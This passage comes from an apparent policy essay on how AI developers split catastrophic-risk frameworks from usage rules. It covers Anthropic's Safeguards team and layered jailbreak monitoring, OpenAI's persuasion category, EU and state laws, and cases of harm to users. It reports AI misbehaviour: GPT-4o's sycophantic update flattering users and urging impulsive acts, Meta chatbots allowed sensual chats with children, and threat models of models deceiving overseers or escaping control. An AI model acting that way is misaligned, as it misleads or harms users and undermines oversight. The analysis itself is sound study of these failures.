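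The Safeguards team, which grew out of a function that Anthropic used to call trust and safety, does much of the day-to-day work on usage rules. An undated job advert from that time, Anthropic's *Trust and Safety Responsible Deployment Policy Lead*, describes a team that would write rules for sectors such as healthcare and finance, guide outside developers and identify risks in new product features. A team with that remit ought to examine the invented assistant's memory before launch. The lead would have final approval of the team's policies, but the advert mentions no authority to delay a feature.

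Before Anthropic releases a model, its Safeguards team tests it in depth on topics in the Usage Policy, a process Anthropic calls policy vulnerability testing. Other tests cover misuse such as fraud and incitement to violence. After release, Anthropic updates the policy and its classifiers (automated filters for prohibited content) as it learns how people use the models.

Enforcement can go beyond closing an account. Protos, citing The Verge, reported that Anthropic passed a customer's chat messages to the police in September 2026 and that she now faces a felony charge in Florida for written threats. Protos is openly hostile to Anthropic, and the report doesn't identify who decided to share the messages. But if it is accurate, the company acts on threats to individuals, a much smaller scale of harm than the RSP covers.

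It is less clear whether the Safeguards team also runs the defences against weapons misuse. The RSP does not assign that work to a particular team, and the Transparency Hub links the Safeguards team to testing under the Usage Policy but does not identify who operates the weapons filters. Still, the tools used for these defences overlap heavily with those used in trust and safety. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says that a strong safety case will probably need restrictions on what the model does, quick detection of Usage Policy violations, or both. Its existing protections include access controls for trusted users and intelligence about attackers, which are both familiar in trust and safety work.

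In 2024, Anthropic described how it planned to combine the defences. Access controls would match the safeguards to the customer. Filters would score a request and the model's answer as the model wrote it. Slower monitoring would start with a model that used little compute and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, and a response team would patch new jailbreaks. Each discovery would help retrain the filters.

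Anthropic therefore most likely keeps the two policies separate but shares some of the operations. Sharing makes sense because a trick for getting past a fraud filter may also work on a weapons filter. But it could also make the two kinds of work compete for resources. The Responsible Scaling Officer must ensure that the RSP has sufficient resources, and that duty doesn't extend to fraud or harassment. If investigators had too many cases, managers would have a written reason in the RSP to protect the weapons work first.

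### What happened to the findings on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the executive summary puts the RSP evaluations under their own heading, alongside the separate compliance framework, and reports other results elsewhere:

| Finding | Covered by an RSP threshold? | Who acts, under published rules |
|---|---|---|
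| Can help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones | Yes | Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions |
| Remains far from replacing Anthropic's researchers | Yes | Same |
| Risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low | Yes | Same |
| Matches or beats Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every reported cyber test | No | The RSP assigns nobody |
| Got worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations in long conversations | No | Safeguards team tests Usage Policy topics; the RSP assigns no decision |
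| Child safety and mental health results are similar to Opus 5's | No | The RSP assigns nobody |
| Slightly more even-handed on political prompts | No | The RSP assigns nobody |
| Refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested as coding and computer-use agents | No | The RSP assigns nobody |

Both the RSP and the usage rules cover biological weapons. Under the RSP, staff assessed how much the model could help an attacker. In the ordinary safety tests, they assessed how it behaved in conversations about such weapons, and it did better than Opus 5. The RSP assessment determined which safeguards the model needed, and the ordinary tests measured part of what those safeguards have to achieve.

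The cyber results show that Anthropic can take a danger seriously even when the RSP sets no threshold for it. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals broader access, and biologists whose work the filters hinder can apply to a similar program. Both programs require someone to judge which customers to trust, as with OpenAI's Astra.

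Anthropic also temporarily set its cyber filters to be stricter than usual while it works on reducing false alarms. That is a cautious choice, but outsiders couldn't learn from the RSP when the stricter setting ends. If the filters had been among the safeguards in a Risk Report, Anthropic would have had to keep them as described or report any noteworthy change.

The findings on surveillance and influence operations are the hardest to reconcile with a narrow policy. Opus 5.5 got worse in both areas, and Anthropic still released it. That may have been reasonable, since Anthropic describes overall performance on these ordinary safety tests as broadly comparable to that of Opus 5. Anthropic may also have internal launch limits for such results. But readers can look up in the RSP what result would matter and who would decide, whereas the summary reports that surveillance results got worse without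 giving a limit.

Anthropic ran the tests on malicious requests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, and Help Net Security reports that it has added a filter that screens a coding agent's actions before they happen. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic emphasised a more flattering result, the best score so far on its automated audit of model behaviour. The audit suggests that the model is less likely to exceed its instructions, but a model can improve in that respect and still be too willing to follow a criminal's instructions.

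Outside testing before release covered less than the system card. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and focused on whether Opus 5.5 was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic says in the system card that external testing was consistent with its own conclusion. METR says in its summary that its work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold, so the work is useful evidence about the model but not an audit of the RSP decision.

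### Does a narrow policy protect attention to catastrophe?

Anthropic has a good practical argument for keeping the RSP short. Work on rare disasters needs help from several departments and can conflict with commercial priorities. A company that promised to prevent every harm with equal urgency might spend most of its time on harms that people already complain about and neglect those that haven't happened yet, such as a pandemic.

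One completed project supports this. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, which rewards people for finding them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with several months of bounty results for its biological-weapons filters, and met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic set the test and judged the result itself. Still, it gave a difficult research project a public deadline, which most safety work doesn't have.

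But the policy's narrow scope hasn't kept it firm. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary in thezvi, lists complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with examples of sacrifices the company had made for caution, such as filtering biology requests very aggressively and delaying the Mythos model. These examples count in his favour because they show that Anthropic sometimes chooses caution, but Calvin's complaint was that the company is no longer committed to doing so.

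*responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post about the February rewrite, defends the change by noting that Anthropic could always revise the RSP and had warned it might if other developers made no similar commitments. This defense is fair, but it weakens the case for treating the RSP as a specially protected promise. The policy still protects a process: a named officer, regular reports, information for the board and a way to complain.

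None of those things has to be limited to catastrophes. Anthropic could leave the RSP as narrow as it is and write a second policy for serious harms to individuals, with its own officer and reports. The argument about attention is a good reason to keep the thresholds separate, but not to give psychological harm or surveillance a weaker process, unless Anthropic has too few staff to run both.

In 2025 Anthropic published an account that sorts harms into categories including physical, psychological, economic and societal. These categories can remind a reviewer that one feature may cause several kinds of damage, but they don't give a hazard an owner. That requires a particular person or team with both the duty and the power to respond.

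The difference shows in how employees can raise concerns. In August 2025 Anthropic listed three ways to do so: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the RSP. An employee who thought the company had skipped a weapons-risk test could use the anonymous channel, and the RSP now guarantees that the board will hear about such reports. A concern that a memory feature was making lonely customers dependent would probably have had to go in the forum.

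## Who is responsible for manipulation, and what have laws changed?

Each kind of review covers some forms of harmful manipulation. Trust-and-safety staff look for propaganda campaigns, responsible-AI reviewers consider whether a product exploits its users, and frontier-risk teams consider whether a model could distort the beliefs of a whole population. All four companies now list harmful manipulation in a frontier-risk document, probably mainly because of European rules. The companies have made much less progress in deciding how much manipulation should stop a release.

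### OpenAI's persuasion scale and its removal

OpenAI treated persuasion as a potential catastrophe before most of its rivals did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) started from the observation that strong persuasion is rare because it takes so much human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI therefore rated models by the kind of human persuasion they could match:

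- **Low:** a low-quality article
- **Medium:** typical human work, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with an ordinary person
- **High:** a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections
- **Critical:** persuasion strong enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that goes against their natural interest

OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, so a high score for persuasion would have blocked a launch just as a high score for biological weapons would. But the levels were rough, and OpenAI called its own thresholds speculative. It's hard to imagine an ordinary laboratory test showing whether a model was as persuasive as a country-wide change agent.

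In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, saying that persuasion didn't meet its new criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It cited its work with C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for recording where content came from, and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Such records help against forged videos but do little for someone being persuaded by a chatbot in a private conversation, because that person already knows where the words come from.

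OpenAI didn't make persuasion a research category either, although it did make one for nuclear weapons. The persuasion category in the 2023 version had included tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access. In 2025, OpenAI moved social engineering to the research category on long-range autonomy and deception to the one on undermining safeguards. It therefore still studies whether a model could deceive its overseers or trick an employee into revealing a password during an attack, but the framework doesn't cover a model's influence over the public.

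OpenAI now addresses manipulation through the Model Spec, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and its misuse investigators. In October 2026 it made human agency one of the Spec's five core values, which according to CNA includes helping users make their own decisions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with its red lines unchanged. A better-written rule may well make models less manipulative, but it doesn't define what result would be bad enough for a release reviewer to delay a launch.

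### Was OpenAI right to remove it?

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions the day after the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be very dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern of companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems get close to posing it.

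OpenAI also had a defender, an AI safety researcher at another organisation who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him. He thought it was reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly dangerous than help with a chemical weapon. That seems right, if incomplete. A model that can persuade someone to buy a false cure can also persuade a frightened patient to accept a real one, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a model is dangerous.

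thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* makes the most detailed objection. OpenAI hadn't explained which of its five criteria persuasion failed, and thezvi could find only one technical explanation, the requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, which Meta had proposed first. thezvi accepts that a framework for catastrophes may not need to cover harms that people can notice and repair after they start, but argues that persuasion can remove the will to repair the damage, because people who have been persuaded see nothing to fix. A model at the critical level might even convince its own testers that it was harmless.

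This is a good argument about a critical model but a weaker one about the models of 2025. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. That is evidence that AI can change firmly held beliefs, and also that a false belief can be undone, at least when somebody tries.

The disagreement depends a lot on where the danger comes from. If it comes mostly from hostile customers, misuse investigators are well placed to find them, since they can see who is running a campaign and how large it is. But if a model becomes so persuasive that its ordinary answers shift what millions of people think, there may be no hostile customer, and only testing the model would reveal the problem in advance.

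Such a test would probably need human participants, so it would be slower and more expensive than an automated benchmark, and a company couldn't easily run one for every minor update. But OpenAI's framework already allows for expensive "deep dives" into biological risk, and the company could similarly commission a persuasion experiment for a major new model.

### Where the four companies put manipulation now

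Google added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework about five months after OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't belong in a framework for severe harm. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, dates version 3.0 of Google's framework, which made the change, to 22 September 2025. The institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists manipulation, weapons and cyberattacks as Google DeepMind's three kinds of misuse.

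Microsoft followed in February 2026 but set no rating thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation, but its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers harmful manipulation along with cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic describes a tiered system for evaluating models against these risks. It keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

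| Company | Manipulation in its own frontier policy | Manipulation in a separate compliance document | Other rules that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, since April 2025 | Yes, without risk tiers | Model Spec, usage policies, misuse investigations |
| Google | Yes, with an exploratory critical level | Apparently no separate document | Model tests for persuasion |
| Microsoft | Yes, without rating thresholds | No separate document | Ban on customers' harmful manipulation; Sensitive Interactions Policy |
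| Anthropic | No | Yes, in a framework with tiers | Usage Policy and tests for influence operations |

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a policy that sets out the company's own view of catastrophic risk and omits manipulation, and a second document, written for regulators, that includes it. Both could have added manipulation to the first document, so it is hard to argue that either company considers it a leading catastrophic risk.

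### What the European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from such models. In July 2025, the EU published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, according to its text in an online edition maintained by Alexander Zacherl. OpenAI signed the code that summer, according to CIO Dive, and Anthropic announced that it intended to sign.

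The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. The code sets no minimum number of deaths, so a campaign that corrupted an election without killing anyone could qualify.

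This outcome wasn't certain while the EU was drafting the code. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament objected to the latest draft because it had changed testing for whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy from mandatory to voluntary. The final list doesn't settle every part of that complaint, but it does stop signatories from ignoring manipulation altogether.

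Two other provisions affect how companies organise the work. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation, including who owns each risk and who checks the work. The second provision addresses the problem of known hazards that nobody is responsible for fixing, but it doesn't require a risk's owner to consult the people who investigate misuse or review products.

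California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is narrower. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, notes that it also protects whistleblowers, exempts smaller companies and lets developers choose their safety measures.

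California defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size. One incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
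- escaping the control of its developer or user

Manipulation isn't on that list. An AI agent that defrauded people without human direction could still qualify, because California treats theft by false pretences as theft, but a propaganda campaign run by people wouldn't.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports. Both states make these companies explain how they handle catastrophic risk, but neither requires them to combine that work with ordinary product review.

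### How manipulation came back at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, 13 months after removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It lists influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. The Frontier Governance Framework, which has the same name as Microsoft's policy, is the framework that California requires and also a public summary of the longer one that OpenAI keeps under the EU code.

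For the other three risks in the document, OpenAI estimates how severe and likely the harm is and describes three tiers of capability. The upper tiers for cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, so staff can use much of the same test evidence for both documents. OpenAI calls most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory.

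OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation. It says that it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk and that monitoring after release may be a better defence than testing before it. The risk is back in a frontier-risk document, but the division of labour is almost the same as in April 2025, with the main work still falling to the staff who look for misuse.

OpenAI's use of investigators to look for hostile customers makes sense for influence operations, because a single request for a political post looks innocent and investigators may recognise a campaign only when hundreds of accounts make similar requests. The approach is less convincing for a model that manipulates people without anyone directing it to, which those investigators could miss. OpenAI also hasn't published a level of persuasive ability that would require stronger safeguards.

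The new document improves on the old arrangement when a product changes. For models covered by European law, OpenAI must update its report to regulators if it has reason to think its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. One example in the document is a change in how OpenAI uses a model or builds it into other systems. A memory feature that let a chatbot tailor its arguments to each person might qualify, if someone judged the added risk of manipulation to be material.

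OpenAI also assigns legal responsibility more precisely than before. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for European purposes. Since California's definition leaves out most manipulation, those directors may have the clearest formal responsibility for manipulation anywhere in OpenAI. It is unclear whether they have the staff or information to challenge a release decision made in San Francisco, and OpenAI hasn't explained how they would do so.

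### Three incidents and two definitions

California's threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times as high as California's for casualties and about 200 times as high for economic damage.

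Suppose a person with basic scientific training gets expert-level help from an OpenAI model and releases a toxic chemical. Suppose also that few people are injured besides those who die, and that little property is damaged. The table shows which documents cover harm on that scale.

| Deaths | California's catastrophic risk? | OpenAI's severe harm? | Which documents apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | No | Model Spec, usage policies and OpenAI's incident response plan |
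| 60 | Yes | No | The same, plus the Frontier Governance Framework |
| 5,000 | Yes | Yes | All of these, plus the Preparedness Framework |

The law's main contribution is in the middle row. An attack that killed 60 people would be among the worst crimes in most countries' recent history, yet it falls well short of OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. California's definition brings such an attack within the frontier-risk document that the company must publish and follow.

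Both definitions concern harm that could happen, so the number of deaths in an attack doesn't determine which rules apply to the model. If five people died only because the attacker chose a small room, the incident might still show that the model could help kill thousands. OpenAI would then have to treat the capability as a danger under both documents. California's reporting duty can also apply below 50 deaths, because a developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model that causes even one death or injury.

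Suppose instead that a group uses the same model during a flood to convince people that an evacuation order is a hoax, and those who believe the lie drown. California's definition wouldn't cover the incident, however many people died, because nobody made a weapon and the model did what its users asked. The Preparedness Framework wouldn't cover it either, because OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion.

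Only the Frontier Governance Framework could apply, and only because OpenAI wrote it for Europe as well as California. Its definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths but isn't limited to them, so even the smallest version of the campaign might count if it had targeted a large population. But with no tiers for manipulation, an OpenAI reviewer would have no agreed way to decide before release whether a model was too good at it.

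### Have the laws joined the processes?

The laws have mostly added another process. In response, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a compliance document alongside their existing policy, and neither moved manipulation into the older policy. Microsoft instead changed its existing framework, which is tidier but has so far produced no thresholds for manipulation. Google has gone furthest by including a critical level for manipulation in its only framework, though it still calls that level exploratory.

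Companies have practical reasons for keeping two documents. The California law makes a company answerable for what it puts in its official framework, so lawyers have reason to promise only what the company is sure to deliver. A separate voluntary policy leaves safety staff freer to set ambitious goals and revise them. But a reader or new employee has to compare definitions to find out which rule applies to a particular danger.

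The processes overlap in some places. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gives recommendations under both of OpenAI's documents, and the Preparedness Framework's rules on who decides apply to both. The company also has a single incident response plan for many kinds of safety failure. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and staff then work out whether the law requires them to report the incident. The plan operates only after something has gone wrong, but it is probably the most useful link for manipulation, since a complaint from one user and evidence of a coordinated campaign can enter the same system.

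An outside audit could test whether these links work, but the duties to check are still limited. OpenAI promises to assess its Frontier Governance Framework itself at least every 12 months and to fix any failure to follow the EU code. Anthropic commissions an outside check of its procedures under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which doesn't cover manipulation.

Illinois may go further by introducing third-party audits of model safety. According to CIO Dive, a bill to do so was awaiting the governor's signature when OpenAI published its framework. The audits wouldn't automatically cover trust and safety or product reviews, but an auditor assessing manipulation could hardly avoid them. OpenAI's main defence against manipulation is monitoring after release, so anyone checking whether it works would have to examine what the misuse investigators find and whether their findings ever change a decision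 about a model.

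## Why did chatbots that harmed users pass release review?

A chatbot can harm its user even when nobody is deliberately using it to persuade them. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, passed OpenAI's release review even though the new version flattered users, fed their anger and urged them to act impulsively. That August, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. The following winter, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real people.

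These failures need different remedies. Combining the reviews could help if reviewers lacked a test or a warning that someone else in the company had, but it probably wouldn't help if the people in charge had the warning and released the chatbot anyway.

### What OpenAI tested before updating GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, is the fullest account of the update. It is frank for a corporate post-mortem, but it is OpenAI's description of its own process.

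During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, brought in fresher data, and made changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

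| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use, judged partly against the Model Spec | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no separate result |
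| Frontier-risk tests | Severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, from potentially frontier models | OpenAI doesn't say whether the update qualified |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

The A/B test was poorly suited to this problem because OpenAI had relied partly on thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it. Users may well give a thumbs-up to a response that praises a bad idea, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to score well.

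The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm users who have no bad intent. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the deployment process.

That left the expert testers, some of whom were more concerned about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy. The decision-makers therefore had to weigh a vague objection against good numbers. OpenAI relied on the numbers and later said that this "was the wrong call". It doesn't say who made the decision.

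Releasing the update despite testers' unease was more defensible than it looks in hindsight, because a company that stopped every update when a tester felt uneasy would release very little. But staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. Someone who connected those discussions with the testers' unease would have had good reason to wait a few days and look more closely.

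OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it had decided to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded quickly, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a mistake that lasted a few days could reach many people.

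After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- add sycophancy tests to the deployment process
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release
- announce small updates and explain their known limitations

The first promise matters most, because it gives testers' judgement a formal place in the decision. OpenAI also concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. That is stricter than its Preparedness Framework, which requires a new review of an incremental update only if the model's capabilities have risen unexpectedly, and capabilities weren't the problem with GPT-4o.

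### How many users show signs of distress

The percentages below are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how often people showed signs of serious distress in ChatGPT, from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users, slightly fewer than the "more than 800 million" in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

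| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

For the second row, 0.15% of 800 million people is 1.2 million. The three rows add up to 2.96 million, but some users show more than one sign, so the total on these estimates is between 1.2 million and 2.96 million a week.

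The estimates are rough because the signs are rare. A detector that catches most real cases will also flag some healthy people, and if it wrongly flagged just 0.07% of healthy users, those false alarms alone would account for the whole psychosis figure. OpenAI acknowledges that small changes in method could move the numbers a lot and that it tolerates some false positives, but it doesn't say whether it corrected the estimates for them. The real figures could also be higher, because a detector can miss people who show the signs.

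The estimates count worrying conversations, so they also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users were in distress before they opened the app, and some may have got useful help. To measure harm, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

Some families have alleged severe harm in court. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself that April after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege that the chatbot coached him in how to end his life, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. The chatbot had also given him links to expert help. The parents' allegation doesn't establish that the sycophantic update played any part.

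In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI admitted to weaknesses that would matter in such a case. It said that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations and across separate ones, and that its filters had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated how serious it was. A test made up of short, single questions would miss problems that appear only in long conversations or across several.

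### Why no catastrophe threshold applies

Suppose bad answers contributed to the death of one in every 10,000 of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning. Those 120 deaths would be more than twice the figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but they would fall outside it because the definition counts deaths from "a single incident" and each of these would be a separate incident. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user may also have done none of the things on California's list, such as helping with a weapon.

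Those 120 deaths would also fall short of OpenAI's higher bar for severe harm. A larger toll could reach it, and death meets the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. The bigger obstacle to applying the Preparedness Framework to these deaths is that it tracks dangerous capabilities. METR found that every frontier policy in its original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds. A chatbot that encourages suicide needn't be more capable than one that helps a suicidal person find a doctor. They differ in how they tend to behave, and an update can worsen a chatbot's behavior without raising any capability score.

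A threshold for this kind of harm would need to be a rate. Reviewers would estimate how often the model responds badly to people at risk, multiply that rate by the number of such people, and decide in advance what result would be too high. The estimate would be uncertain, but so are estimates of how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that frontier frameworks also tend to focus on predefined risk categories and don't define processes for detecting emerging threats. Every company assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. For its frontier team to catch the next unexpected harm, a company would have to change how the team looks for risks, as well as who reads its reports.

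### What companies test now

OpenAI made some changes before it had new release tests. In September 2025 it said it was starting to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which it said applied its safety rules more consistently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) also reported plans to strengthen protections for teenagers and let users add trusted contacts.

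Before October, OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm but not emotional reliance or other mental-health emergencies. That month, OpenAI added those to the tests for future models, almost six months after admitting that its research on emotional reliance wasn't part of the deployment process. It released GPT-5 between the admission and the change.

OpenAI reported large improvements in an updated version of GPT-5:

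| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers in automated tests, GPT-5 of August | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable answers in automated tests, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as clinicians rated them | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated fall in undesired answers in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

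OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that staff built the new tests around cases that existing models were getting wrong, so the August scores don't mean that GPT-5 mishandled 73% of conversations with psychotic users. The scores do suggest that a model could pass the older tests while having serious weaknesses in areas OpenAI already knew about.

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests showed. On emotional reliance, unacceptable answers fell from 50% to 3% in the automated test, a drop of 94%, while clinicians saw a drop of 42%. Part of the difference may be that the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5. Another possible reason is that OpenAI used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to grade it. This resembles the problem with the thumbs-up ratings but is milder,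 because outside mental-health experts had reviewed the guides.

The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, although two experts reached the same conclusion about an answer only 71% to 77% of the time. That leaves plenty of doubt about borderline answers. A company can still set a minimum score for release, but OpenAI didn't state one in October.

Other companies address similar harms in different documents. Anthropic reports mental-health results in its system cards, and Microsoft has its Sensitive Interactions Policy. More unusually, xAI made sycophancy part of its frontier-risk policy.

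xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), updated on 30 December 2025, listed sycophancy as a tendency that could make loss of control more likely and cited OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode. It said that xAI might measure sycophancy with a test introduced by Anthropic. But the only pass mark in that part of the policy was for dishonesty, on a benchmark that checks whether a model lies under pressure. A model could be dishonest in almost half the cases and still qualify for release. Because sycophancy had no pass mark, listing it in the policy didn't give reviewers a clear reason to stop a flattering model.

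### What Meta's reviewers approved

Meta's failure is different because its written rules allowed the harmful behaviour. In August 2025, Reuters obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what to treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. The rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Global News' republication of the Reuters story. A chatbot could also praise a child's attractiveness, but it couldn't describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

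Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the rules, according to the document. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently.

Given Stone's reply, either senior reviewers read the examples and accepted them, or they approved a very long document without noticing that parts of it contradicted another policy. The second would be careless but less damning. Either way, people from several departments had looked at one set of rules and approved it, which is roughly what advocates of joint review want. Involving more departments doesn't help much if none of them reads the examples, or if each assumes that another has checked them.

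Meta removed the passages only after Reuters asked about them. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, US Senator Markey criticised the company for not revising its rules until the report made them public. His timing is slightly off, since Meta acted before the story appeared. But his main point holds, because an outside reporter, rather than Meta's own review, prompted the change.

Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' regulation of speech at Stanford, told Reuters that a platform allowing a user to post troubling content is different from a platform producing it. That difference may help explain how such rules come about. Trust-and-safety teams are used to deciding what to remove from other people's posts. If Meta's staff approached the chatbot the same way, they may have asked what was bad enough to forbid, even though the company was choosing what its own product would say to a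 child. This is a guess about their reasoning, but the document does say that acceptable answers weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

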